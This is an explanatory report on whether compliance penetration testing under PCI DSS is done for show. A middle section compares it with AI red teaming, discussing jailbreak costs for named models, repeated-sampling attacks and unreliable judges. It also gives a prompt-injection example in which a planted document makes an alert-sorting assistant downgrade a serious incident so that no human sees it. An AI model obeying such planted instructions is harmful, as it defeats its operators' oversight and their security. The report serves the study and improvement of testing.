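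The main finding was that the market failed before and after the practical test, when client and tester agreed on what the client was buying and when the tester delivered the results. Certification schemes had raised the technical skill of British testers, and most of those interviewed thought the UK was ahead of other countries in this. One client complained that "you need to be an expert yourself to buy an expert". Some testers blamed the clients, who one said were "just looking for a tick in the box". These complaints describe the two kinds of buyer in the argument about weak tests, those who cannot recognise quality and those who do not want it.

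If the finding is right, it changes what a bank can conclude from a pass. Certifying the tester's skill does not help much if the client chose the wrong systems to test or the report leaves out information its readers need.

However, the study scrutinized the technical work less than the other phases of testing. Knowles and colleagues knew that testers were hostile to any standard for the technical work, so they deliberately focused the study on the other phases, where they were then more likely to find problems. They did not observe any tests or repeat one to see what the first tester had missed. Most of the people who could vouch for the testers' technical skill were testers themselves or worked for the bodies that certify them. The study was also a joint project with BSI, the British standards body, and it recommended new standards. None of this makes the complaints about buying and reporting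 wrong, and clients and testers agreed on many of them.

### How long a pass stays true

Even an accurate pass gets out of date. Verizon, a telecoms company that also assesses firms against PCI DSS, publishes figures from interim checks, which assessors carry out some months before a firm's annual assessment. According to its *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024), only 14.3% of the firms checked in 2023 met every requirement that applied to them, though nearly all had passed an earlier assessment. The best year was 2016, with 55.4%.

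These figures exaggerate the disorder, because a firm that misses a single control counts as non-compliant. In 2023, the firms were missing only 4.5% of the controls the standard required. A firm with an incomplete inventory and one whose payment database is open to anyone both count as non-compliant in the headline figure.

The yearly changes in full compliance mean less than they seem to. The published percentages fit a group of about 34 firms in 2022 and about 63 in 2023, so the fall from 32.4% to 14.3% was probably a change from 11 fully compliant firms to 9 in a larger group. Verizon attributes part of the fall to the work of moving to version 4 of the standard. The figure for 2015 also differs between reports, from 37.1% in Verizon (2016) to 48.4% in the 2024 report. Still, more than half of the firms fell short of full compliance in seven of the nine years from 2015 to 2023, and about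 45% did in the best year.

Of the standard's twelve requirements, firms were worst at maintaining Requirement 11, which covers security testing, in every year from 2014 to 2023. In 2023, 47.6% of firms met all of it, while about 68% met the part on penetration testing and 62% the part on scans. In 2014, only 33% of companies tested adequately, according to Verizon figures reported by Hackett (2015) in *Why system testing, a critical aspect of data security, is worsening*. This was seven percentage points lower than the year before, although compliance with the other eleven requirements had risen.

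So a third or more of these firms, most of which had been certified before, had a problem with the testing meant to support their next certificate. This is consistent with the complaint that firms treat tests as an annual chore. It does not show that the tests they had bought were weak, because the figures record whether a firm met the requirement and give little information about how hard the tester tried.

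According to Verizon's 2015 report, as quoted in Digital Transactions, a certificate shows only that a company could demonstrate compliance "at that moment, for the selected sample of sites, devices, and systems checked". Verizon's summary of the report, *Data Breaches Linked to Lack of PCI Standards Compliance* (2015), states that 28% of firms were still fully compliant less than a year after validation. If that was typical, most of the certificates in a bank's files would no longer have been true.

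### Breaches at certified firms

Critics of compliance point to companies that lost card data while holding a certificate. In 2013 the American retailer Target lost the details of 40 million payment cards through insecure practices on its internal networks. Rahaman and colleagues note that it was marked as compliant with PCI DSS. Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor that criminals broke into in 2008, had also passed its assessment.

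Cases like these show that certified firms can still be breached, which few people dispute. They do not show whether certification reduces the number of breaches.

*Data Breach Findings and Mitigation Actions for the Payment System* (Jones and Chan, 2015), a presentation by two Visa managers, covers a wider set of cases and draws on forensic reports about American merchants. Most of the large merchants that suffered a breach had completed their PCI assessment beforehand, but none of the small ones had. The two findings seem to contradict each other, since the first makes compliance look useless and the second makes it look like excellent protection.

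Neither conclusion follows, because the figures lack a comparison with merchants that had no breach. Large merchants have to prove their compliance every year, so most of them probably have, breached or not. The smallest often don't have to. If, say, only 5% of the smallest had completed an assessment, there would be a 36% chance that a group of 20 breached merchants chosen at random included none that had been assessed. Jones and Chan don't give the actual share. Small merchants made up 93% of the breaches that Visa recorded worldwide in 2014 and 2015, but they also make up the great majority of merchants.

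They report that at most of the large merchants that had been assessed, the systems the intruders broke into did not match what the assessor had examined. The firm may have changed its network after an honest assessment, in which case the certificate was out of date. Or the assessor may have seen an incomplete picture from the start, which is what critics mean when they say that clients narrow the scope. The same merchants had weak separation between card systems and the rest of the network, and tested their applications poorly. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI Council Publishes Guidance on Penetration Testing* (2015) acknowledged that intruders often get into networks that firms had considered out of scope, because the separation was poor. Both observations give the critics some support, though a careless firewall change after the test would produce the same evidence.

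### The reply that no breached firm was compliant

The PCI Security Standards Council's standard answer to cases like Target is that nobody can breach a fully compliant company, so any company that suffers a breach cannot have been compliant (Vijayan, 2015). Vijayan notes that this may sound circular but that Verizon had data to support it.

Verizon claimed that it had not found a single company compliant at the time of its breach. News reports differ on the period this covers. Lincoln Daily News reports that it covers ten years of investigations, whereas eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Does Not Mean Companies Are Secure From Breaches* limits it to breaches in 2014.

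Finding no compliant firms among many breached ones would be good evidence that compliant firms are safer, provided that the investigators judged breached and unbreached firms in the same way. In 2014 about 20% of the firms that Verizon assessed were fully compliant at the interim check. If compliance made no difference and intruders struck at random, about one breached firm in five should have been compliant. The chance of finding no compliant firms among 10 breached ones would then be 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11%. Among 20 it would be about 1%.

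That condition is hard to meet. An assessor making an interim check looks at a sample of systems and does not know where the weak spot is. An investigator after a breach knows which server the intruder used, and examines that server and everything connected to it. Suppose that an examination this thorough would find some fault at 95% of all firms, breached or not. The chance of finding a fault at all 20 of 20 breached firms then rises from 1% to 36%, even if compliance makes no difference.

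The intruder may also have caused some of the faults. An attacker may switch off a server's logging or open a way out through the firewall, and either change breaks a requirement. Unless the investigator can reconstruct the state of the network just before the break-in, they will count the effects of the attack as evidence of earlier non-compliance.

PCI DSS requires firms to fix exploitable weaknesses, restrict access to card data and monitor their systems. If an intruder still gets in and takes the data unnoticed, an investigator can nearly always name a requirement that must have failed. If compliance is judged this way, no breach could ever count as evidence against the standard, and the council's reply is true by definition. A card company may also fine a merchant whose non-compliance led to a breach.

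*8 out 10 businesses fail interim PCI compliance assessment* (Hospitality Technology, 2015) reports a better comparison from Verizon than its clean sweep. Verizon found that, since 2009, breached organisations had complied with a number of the controls less often than normal. This compares breached firms with others, and because it looks at each control separately, a single fault affects it less. It suggests that having the controls in place helps. But the two groups still faced different examinations, and firms that neglect one control probably neglect other things that the standard does not cover.

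Even if the council is right that full compliance keeps intruders out, its reply does not help anyone who has to rely on a certificate. Target was certified when it was breached, so on this view it was not fully compliant at the time. The bank could not have known that, because it learns whether a firm has passed but cannot see whether the firm is still compliant. The council defends the standard by conceding that a certified firm may not be compliant, but the critics' complaint was mainly about how little a pass shows.

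Judging compliance before any breach would avoid most of these problems. An examiner would record each firm's compliance on a fixed date, without knowing which firms intruders would later get into, and then track any breaches that followed.

### What a direct measurement would take

None of these studies compares breach rates among firms that had a thorough penetration test, a weak one or none. Such a comparison would need many firms, because serious breaches are fairly rare. If 2% of firms with weak tests suffered one in a year and thorough testing halved that rate, a researcher would have to follow about 2,300 firms in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Verizon's figures for 2023 seem to come from about 63 firms.

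Comparing firms' breach rates would not be enough to show whether thorough tests improve security. Firms that pay for thorough tests probably also have better staff and larger budgets, which might themselves reduce breaches. These firms may also be bigger targets. And a firm that tests well may notice break-ins that a careless firm would miss, which would make good testing look harmful. Assigning tests to firms at random would deal with the first two problems, but somebody would have to pay for the tests and persuade firms to accept whichever kind they were assigned.

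Measuring how thorough the tests are would be much easier. A researcher could repeat the experiment with the planted flaws on a copy of a retailer's internal network, hire ten testing firms without telling them that it was a trial, and count the flaws each one found. This would show how much testers differ and whether more expensive tests find more flaws, but not whether good tests prevent breaches. Ten penetration tests at $20,000 each would cost $200,000, compared with the $1,198 that Rahaman and colleagues spent on their scans. An experiment on assessors would be even harder to arrange. Rahaman and colleagues left out on-site audits partly because they could not have tested them without the cooperation of the companies that sell them.

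## Whether AI red teaming has the same problem

Critics of compliance tests object that the client wants a pass, chooses its own tester and scope, and shows the result to outsiders who cannot judge it. AI developers that commission red teaming are in much the same position, except that in most cases nobody yet requires them to pass.

### AI developers as clients

A developer usually wants to release its model on schedule. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for outside audits of leading AI companies, partly because companies press their safety teams to narrow the scope or approve a release early. They also list reasons a developer might want thorough testing, such as finding a flaw before it causes an expensive incident. British and American government institutes have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Motives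 therefore vary among developers, as they do among merchants. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that test models, so they know the practice firsthand but would also benefit from mandatory audits.

Developers have more control over their tests than merchants do. PCI DSS sets a minimum scope and a yearly deadline, and larger merchants have an assessor who checks both. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside testing of AI developers in January 2026 was voluntary and done under confidential contracts that developers negotiated one by one, and an evaluator that embarrassed a developer risked losing access to its next model. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which describes a public red teaming exercise, repeats the criticism that in-house teams are not "sufficiently blinded" and favour the developer's own categories of harm over those that users might name.

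The choice of categories can change the result a great deal. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that jailbreaking one model, or getting past its safeguards, took about five hours for a narrow group of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Developers publish their test results in a system card, and if this model's card covered only the biological requests, a reader could wrongly conclude that its safeguards were as strong in every category. The developer may have had a good reason to protect against biological weapons first, just as the payment card industry has a good reason to put card data first, but the card could still mislead readers.

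It is also hard to tell how good a test was. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often left out the methods and sometimes did not name the outside testers. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack worked, but this number may not help much because an automated judge usually decides which attacks worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which attacks work half the time on each of two models. A judge that is right 80% of the time on both can still produce rates of 46% for one model and 60% for the other, if it misses more successful attacks on the first and counts more failed attacks as successes on the second.

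Anyone with an account can attack a released chatbot to check a report on it, although the developer's terms of use may forbid this. An acquiring bank cannot do the same with a retailer's internal network. Outsiders also cannot check reports on models that a company uses only internally, or repeat tests that need special access.

Businesses, investors, insurers and governments rely on AI test results less formally than a bank relies on a PCI assessment. They have no certificate to ask for, and Brundage and colleagues note that the criteria for passing an evaluation are often implicit. A developer can therefore publish whatever results it likes, and needn't look for the cheapest test that a standard will accept. The worry with AI is that tests are done for show, or "security theater", a phrase that Feffer, Sinha and colleagues brought into this debate in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*.

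### The case for a single discipline

If AI red teaming is a branch of security testing, the security industry's fixes should carry over fairly easily. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) treat it as one, calling it a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming. Most of them work at Carnegie Mellon University, several at its Software Engineering Institute.

Sinha and colleagues argue that a team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, does not imitate a real attacker. A chatbot or a self-driving car consists of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and an attacker will target whichever part is weakest. They add that security testers already have methods that AI testers lack, including rules of engagement, ways of modelling particular attackers, and procedures for reporting flaws to everyone affected. As an example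 of what happens without such procedures, they cite researchers who found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models and told OpenAI, which patched the flaw. Google later released models with the same flaw.

They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming as evidence that the two fields work separately. The review sorted the papers by which stages of an engagement they reported. None of the AI papers reported agreeing terms with the system's owner beforehand, scanning the system, analysing it for vulnerabilities or exploiting its ordinary software. All 99 reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the 69 cyber papers did.

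This comparison is weaker evidence about practice than it seems. The score of 99 out of 99 is hardly surprising, since a researcher who attacks a public model for a paper has no client to agree a scope with, and a paper probably counts as AI red teaming because it attacks AI. But people who attended DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas, noticed the same narrowness. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that "AI red teaming" had become shorthand at the conference for attacking a language model through its prompts. A year earlier, CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* reported that some experts considered such attacks closer to stress-testing software than to cyber red teaming.

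The opposing view is that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own institutions. Its supporters want separate centres to coordinate reports of AI flaws and separate bounty programmes to pay people who find them. They fear that existing security procedures would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security* says that penetration testing examines networks and software, while AI red teaming examines a model's behaviour and decisions.

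Sinha and colleagues reply that even if AI systems differ in kind from other software, their vulnerabilities don't, because attackers ignore the distinction. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together, and good controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. They add that security testing has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and connected household devices. *AI Red Teaming*, from the American government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, took a similar position, treating the practice as a subset of established testing and urging evaluators to "avoid reinventing the wheel".

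The reply is convincing for a model that can act on other systems. If a hidden instruction in a web page makes an assistant forward a user's e-mails, the fault lies partly in the model and partly in the permissions somebody gave it. The reply is less convincing for a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent, because nobody has broken into anything and the software may be working as designed. Sinha and colleagues themselves advise security teams to bring in chemists and psychologists for such harms.

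Neither side says much about incentives, which are the main complaint about compliance tests. Sinha and colleagues set out the duties that host and tester should owe each other, and want AI testers to adopt formal rules of engagement. PCI tests have had written scopes and rules for years, and clients have used those documents to keep testers away from the systems that mattered. A team that combined both kinds of skill would do better work, but the developer could still decide what it tested.

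### Criticism from security practitioners

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, make a broader version of the complaint about narrow scope. They trace red teaming back to Prussian war games and describe it as a way of questioning a plan, which should begin before anyone builds the system. For an AI product, they would first ask whether the problem needs AI at all. In their view, current practice concentrates on flaws in finished models and neglects the people, data and software around them. They also warn that testing becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks the findings, fixes what it can and checks the fixes. PCI DSS already requires fixes and a retest, so compliance testing is ahead on this point. Their proposal covers seven stages, from conception to retirement. It would probably find more problems, but an outsider would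 struggle to tell whether a company had really done it.

*The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, the conference's first report for policymakers, made the bluntest criticism under the heading "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". DEF CON Franklin published it in February 2025. Sven Cattell, who leads the conference's AI Village, had just run its second public exercise in attacking a language model. The village paid 48 of the nearly 500 participants a total of $7,850 in bounties, and the top earner had never heard of model evaluations before the event.

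Cattell argued that nobody can properly red team a model in public without an adequate description of what it is supposed to do. Developers publish model cards to provide this, but he thought most were inadequate. He also thought "red teaming" had come to mean running a set of evaluations and reporting the scores. Evaluations test for known problems, while a red team should look for unknown ones. He wanted developers to first state a model's intended uses and restrictions, then run standing programmes through which outsiders could report flaws.

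The Almanack's policy advice goes further and recommends secure design instead of "penetrate and patch", the habit of breaking a system, repairing the hole and breaking it again. This is closer to Meer's objection to penetration tests than to the complaint about compliance, because it would apply even if every developer commissioned honest and skilful tests. Cattell's exercise is some evidence that AI red teaming does not have the same problem as penetration testing done for compliance, since by his account participants produced better evaluations on security topics than those already available.

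### Flaws that nobody can fully patch

The retest that follows a PCI test works because the flaws it checks, such as an open port or a default password, can be fixed. Many flaws in AI models have no comparable fix. For example, Sinha and colleagues write that researchers had studied adversarial examples (images altered so that a classifier misreads them) for over a decade with little progress on making models resist them. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, 2024) includes the lesson that AI safety and security will never be "solved".

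Ordinary security also has a few flaws like this. Sinha and colleagues mention Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks, which is insecure but too widely used to replace. In such cases, the industry patches known attacks and makes the remaining ones take more resources to carry out. Cattell describes the goal of AI security in almost the same way, as ensuring that any break takes substantial resources and doesn't last long.

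By 2026 some developers had made jailbreaks much more expensive. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI (2026) ran the same attacks on four leading models in July and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cyberattacks. For Grok 4.5 the estimate was $58 for an attack that worked in every field and $24 for one that worked on cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Every weakness it found belonged to a known type with a known defence, so the developers of the two weaker models could have reduced these flaws but had not.

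A determined attacker could still afford the higher price. It is not far above the $5,000 to $10,000 Meer quoted for a zero-day, although FAR.AI's figure is the cost of a search with its own toolkit, not a market price. An expert could do better, and against some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but also that, of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other.

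Retesting can therefore transfer to AI if testers measure more than they do for PCI. A PCI tester checks whether an attack still works. Someone retesting a model would also need to measure how much more effort it takes to attack the model successfully after the fix, including with attacks the developer has not seen.

### Attacks that work only sometimes

A default password that works once normally works every time, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request many times and then comply. A tester who tries an attack once and gets a refusal has learned very little about whether the attack can succeed.

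Suppose an attack has a chance *p* of working on each try and the tries are independent. The chance that it fails on all *n* tries is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the attack works once in 100 tries on average, a tester who makes 100 tries will miss the flaw about 37% of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37).

| How often the attack works | Missed after 10 tries | Missed after 100 tries | Missed after 1,000 tries |
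|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60% | 0.6% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A tester needs 299 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing an attack that works once in 100 tries succeed at least once. Attackers as a group can easily make that many. If 1,000 people each try it once, about ten will succeed.

Retests have the same problem. Suppose a tester reports the one-in-100 attack, the developer changes nothing, and the tester then repeats it 100 times. There is a 37% chance that all 100 attempts fail, in which case the report may record a fix that the developer never made.

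Real tries are not fully independent. If the developer sets the model to always give its most likely answer, the tester learns little more from 100 repeats of the same request than from one, and varying the wording would be better. Where answers do vary, repetition is surprisingly effective. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2, an older model from Meta, using no trick except asking each one 50 times with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one of the model's answers as harmful. In an earlier study with a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreaking techniques had reached 88% on the same model.

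A success rate therefore means little unless the number of tries is also known. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which one technique scored 89% and another 31%. The first score was based on the most harmful of 392 answers to each request, and the second on a single answer.

This difference still holds in late 2026, but testers can deal with it if they have the budget. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) calls for reports to give success rates and test conditions. Software can make the repeated attempts, and FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts, enough for about 300 tries at each of 1,000 attacks. Judging the results is harder. An attack that works once in 100 tries produces about three real successes in 300, but an automated judge that wrongly flags 5% of refusals would add about 15 false ones, and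 someone has to read all 18.

### What counts as a breach

Testers of AI models often have no agreement on what counts as a flaw, whereas the client and tester in a PCI test can easily agree that copying the card database is a breach. CSET reports that the organisers of Cattell's exercise had no standard definition, so they counted behaviour as a flaw if it significantly violated the model card. Participants also had to show statistically that their inputs were likely to produce bad outputs, and a team of judges spent the weekend evaluating the reports by hand.

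Without a definition of what counts as a breach, a test can report breaches that did not happen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined requests that an earlier study had classed as harmful and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They also looked at ten requests in the earlier study's political activities category. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that answering two clearly would not, and that the other seven were borderline. The earlier study had reported success rates of over 80% in that category and treated them as a failure of OpenAI's models.

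In July 2026, Allahbakhsh and colleagues proposed defining penetration of an AI system as getting it to behave in a way that defeats one of its operational objectives, using a route that is feasible under stated assumptions about the attacker. In their example, an attacker plants instructions in a document that is later read by an assistant that sorts a company's security alerts. The assistant then downgrades a serious incident, so no human looks at it. This counts as penetration because the assistant has failed at its job, even though nobody has stolen a password or entered a server. An odd or offensive answer would count only if an attacker could bring it about and it defeated an objective.

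This works well for a product with one clear purpose. A general chatbot has thousands of uses, and somebody has to write down the objectives before the test. If the developer writes them alone, it can leave out the awkward ones, just as a merchant can leave a system out of scope.

FAR.AI's threshold of three-quarters is clear enough for comparing models, but it is one organisation's choice. A jailbreak that works on 70% of requests does not count, although an attacker may need only one answer. So in late 2026 testers have several usable definitions of a breach, but no shared one that an outsider could apply to every developer.

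### Who is harmed, and who could demand a pass

Sinha and colleagues observe that cyber red teaming mainly concerns harm to the organisation under test, while AI can also harm its users and other people. The difference is smaller for testing under PCI DSS, because a break-in at a shop also hurts cardholders and their banks. The card companies can pass some of that cost back to the shop through fines, since the shop has agreed to their rules. But the victim of a fraud planned with a chatbot usually has no contract with the chatbot's developer.

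Attackers can also choose among models. A shop that secures its card data protects it even if other shops don't secure theirs. But a developer whose model refuses to help with a weapon prevents much less harm if the attacker can switch to another model whose safeguards can be broken for $58. Careful testing by one company therefore has limited value to the public unless its competitors test too.

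Some harm does fall on parties with bargaining power. The company that uses the alert-sorting assistant is harmed directly when the assistant fails, and it could refuse to buy from a developer that has no satisfactory test to show. Large customers already have a precedent in conventional security, where some leading AI developers undergo standard audits of their controls. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessment of AI-specific risks was far less developed.

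No organization yet does what the card companies do, which is to require everyone in the market, by contract, to pass a test. The closest candidate that Brundage and colleagues describe is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to get independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Signatories are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act, but signing is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. Insurers could require tests as a condition of cover, but some were excluding harm from AI altogether. Governments could require tests when they buy AI, but in July 2026 FAR.AI was still presenting its minimum standard as a possible requirement for public contracts.

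Without a mandate, AI red teaming avoids the worst form of the compliance problem for now, but developers are also free to do little testing or none. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people full time to evaluate the safety of leading models. If a mandate came soon, new sellers would so have to supply many of the extra tests, and buyers would have as much trouble identifying competent sellers as they have had with penetration testers.

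## Which systems are tested, and when

A client can get an easy pass even from an honest and skilful tester by leaving its weakest systems out of the scope, or by changing its network soon after the test and showing people the same report for the rest of the year. The payment card industry has rules against both practices, while AI developers have the same opportunities and far fewer rules.

### Where the card industry draws the boundary

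The scope of a PCI test must include the firm's cardholder data environment and every system that connects to it or could endanger it if an intruder took that system over. The PCI Security Standards Council mentions servers that check passwords, provide remote access or keep logs, and tells firms to consider their backup sites too.

A firm may leave a system out only if an intruder who fully controlled it still could not affect the security of the card data. The retailer with 400 machines can leave out its security cameras if a firewall blocks all traffic from them to the twenty machines that handle card data. It cannot leave out a laptop used to administer the payment database, even if the laptop never holds a card number.

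Testers then attack from several starting points. In the external test, they attack whatever the firm exposes to the internet, such as its web shop and remote-access service. In the internal test, they start from the office network and also from inside the cardholder data environment. Testing from inside that environment is a newer requirement. In 2015, the PCI Security Standards Council said firms did not have to do it. Finally, in the segmentation check, testers look for routes to the card systems from networks the firm believes it has cut off. If they find one, the council expects the firm either to close it or to have the testers run a full attack through it.

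Some software inside the boundary gets a lighter test. If a firm runs an ordinary webmail program that it did not write, the 2015 guidance says testers usually need only check that the firm has set it up properly and keeps it up to date. This is reasonable because the firm cannot rewrite the program, but an intruder can still use a flaw in it.

The firm sets this boundary itself, though the council recommends that it review the list with the tester and the assessor. Firms have always had to check their scope before an assessment, but according to the Cloud Security Alliance, many neglected this because the standard had no separate requirement for an assessor to mark as met or not met. Version 4 added one, so the firm must now document and confirm its scope every 12 months and after any significant change, and the assessor must check the result independently.

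A firm can also reduce how many requirements apply to the systems in scope. According to GuidePoint Security's *Recent Update to FAQ Regarding SAQ Eligibility Criteria*, the council told merchants, in an answer on its website, to work out with their assessors whether the conditions for a shorter questionnaire could narrow a full assessment. Many merchants and assessors used the answer to justify leaving requirements out, and the council changed it on 31 August 2026. GuidePoint sells compliance advice, so it gains when merchants worry about the change, but the episode shows that a convenient interpretation can last a long time when client and assessor both like it.

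### How an untested path defeats segmentation

Segmentation is optional under PCI DSS. The PCI Security Standards Council recommends it because it makes the assessment smaller and cheaper and reduces the risk to card data. When segmentation works, our retailer is right to have its testers focus on twenty machines rather than 400, because an intruder who takes over a camera can't use it to reach the payment database.

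The PCI Security Standards Council gives an example of this in its case study of a hosting company. The testers exploited weak password settings on the company's office network and took over several accounts, but could not get from there to the card systems. The company correctly concluded that the weak passwords did not affect its compliance. But all its other customers, who had no card data to protect, had their servers on that office network, so the weak passwords still mattered to them.

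Segmentation fails when a path between networks is missing from the network diagram. Two of the four hidden risks in *Beyond the Checkbox*, a talk by Sosa, Ziegler and Johnson of the security firm Novacoast, are paths of this kind. One is a "dual-homed" machine, which is connected to two networks at once. Suppose a manager at our retailer connects a laptop to the office network wirelessly and to the till network by cable. The testers scan from the office network, and the firewall correctly blocks everything. But an intruder who tricks the manager into opening a malicious file can reach the till network through the laptop, without passing the firewall. The testers would have found this only by taking over the laptop or noticing its second connection.

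The other hidden path runs through the service that issues digital certificates, which people and machines use to prove who they are on a Microsoft network. If the service is misconfigured, an ordinary employee may be able to get a certificate in an administrator's name and use it to log in to the card systems. Sosa and colleagues say this service is rarely in scope. Under the council's definition it should be, since an intruder who controlled it could reach the card data. In both cases the rule is sound, but the firm has applied it with incomplete knowledge of its own network.

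Such mistakes seem to be common among firms that suffer breaches. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance Clarifies Scoping Principles Outlined in the PCI Data Security Standard* (2016) said that investigators kept finding companies that had not known the breached systems held card data. In the council's *Council CTO Discusses Scoping and Segmentation Guidance*, its chief technology officer, Troy Leach, explained that attackers target out-of-scope systems because firms watch them less closely.

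Sampling creates another gap. On a very large network, testers are allowed to check a representative subset of the separated networks, as long as they cover every method of separation. The clothing chain's testers, for example, examined only two of its six supposedly identical shops. If one of the six had been set up wrongly, testers who picked two at random would have missed it two times out of three, and a client that picked the shops itself could have made sure they missed it. The standard tells assessors to choose their own samples, without influence from the firm, and to vary them each year, but the guidance for penetration testers has no equally firm rule.

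### Clients who narrow the scope on purpose

Readers can't tell from a report whether the scope was narrowed deliberately or by honest mistake. The best evidence of deliberate narrowing comes from the British interviews by Knowles and colleagues, and concerns the government's CHECK scheme. Public bodies needed a CHECK test to comply with the rules of the Public Services Network, which connects them. Several clients said that other organisations were intentionally narrowing the scope so that testers would find less. They blamed the scheme for being punitive, since any problem found made an organisation look worse than its peers.

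This evidence is partly hearsay. The clients were describing their peers, and none is reported as admitting to the practice. Two testing firms said only that they had heard of such cases. Although a client is unlikely to tell a tester why it left a system out, testers see the scope of every job and might be expected to have met the practice firsthand. Some clients may also have set a narrow scope because they didn't know what they needed. Interviewees thought that only larger organisations knew this, and the government's guidance on scoping a CHECK test had two pages of content.

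One client wanted a broad scope because a single test of everything costs less than testing the systems the scheme covers and the rest separately. But under the scheme, the broad test would also have revealed more of the client's faults. A scheme that punishes findings can therefore lead a client to pay for separate tests to keep some faults hidden. If the scheme punished only faults left unfixed after a deadline, the client would have less to fear from a broad test. PCI DSS is closer to this, since it requires firms to fix exploitable weaknesses and retest. Even so, each extra system in scope may add to the cost of repairs.

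### Who should set the scope

The client knows its network best but has the strongest motive to leave things out. The tester knows how intruders move and would probably ask about the certificate service. However, testers earn more from a larger scope and may lose the client if they insist on one. An assessor can refuse a scope that is too small, but works mostly from documents the client supplies. In some schemes an authority sets or approves the scope.

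Having the client list everything it owned, and someone else agree to each exclusion, would solve part of the problem. Our retailer would have to justify leaving out the cameras, perhaps by saying that the testers had checked that the firewall blocks them. Leaving out the manager's laptop would be harder to justify. The testers would also need time to look for machines that the client had forgotten to list.

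Publishing the exclusions would go further. The report that the PCI Security Standards Council recommends already states the scope and any limits on the testers, but the acquiring bank does not normally see it. If the bank received a list of what the testers had left out, it could ask why nobody had tested the web shop, or give the pass less weight. That would make a narrow scope less useful to the client, who depends on one pass looking like any other.

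Intruders could also use a public list of exclusions to decide where to start. A retailer could avoid this by publishing only categories ("two of six shops") and giving the details to the bank in confidence. A bigger worry is that such a list can make careless firms look better than careful ones. A firm with a complete inventory might disclose thirty exclusions, while one that had never counted its machines might disclose three. Readers would need to see the exclusions next to the total number of systems, and somebody would have to check that total.

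### How soon a test goes out of date

Besides the yearly penetration test, companies that handle card data for others must test their segmentation every six months, because they tend to have larger networks that change more often. A firm that tests slightly late can still pass if it followed its process for noticing missed tests.

The firm must also test again after a significant change. In 2015 the council left it to each firm to decide what counted as significant. The current standard from the PCI Security Standards Council lists six kinds of change that a firm must at least consider:

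- new hardware, software or network equipment in the cardholder data environment
- replacements or major upgrades of what is already there
- changes in how card data flows or where the firm stores it
- changes to the boundary of the environment or the scope of the assessment
- changes to supporting systems, such as those for logging and monitoring
- changes to the outside suppliers that support the environment

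The firm still decides whether a change on the list is significant, and a firm that wants to avoid paying for another test will tend to decide it is not. The segmentation rule is stricter, because any change to the controls that separate the networks requires a new check.

Neither rule helps much with changes that nobody notices. For example, an engineer may open a firewall port so that a supplier can repair a till, then forget to close it, or nobody may remove a contractor's account after the contractor leaves. Security staff call this gradual departure from the intended settings "configuration drift". Sosa and colleagues list it among the lessons of hundreds of tests and audits, and advise firms to watch for it between assessments. They sell such services, but Verizon also finds that compliance falls between annual assessments, which is consistent with their account.

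Weekly tests by a mediocre tester can leave flaws open for less time than yearly tests by an excellent one. Suppose a flaw appears at a random moment, and each test has a chance *d* of finding it. If the tests are *T* apart, the flaw stays open for *T*(1/*d* − 1/2) on average. That is nine months for a yearly test that finds 80% of such flaws, and nine and a half weeks for a weekly test that finds only 10%.

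The formula assumes that each test has an independent chance of finding a flaw. If the weekly tests are run by software that cannot detect a certain kind of flaw, all 52 tests in a year will miss it.

### AI agents and professional testers on a live network

Continuous testing by people is too expensive for most firms. AI agents, which are language models that can run tools and carry out long tasks by themselves, could make it affordable. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the first thorough comparison of AI agents and human testers on a live network.

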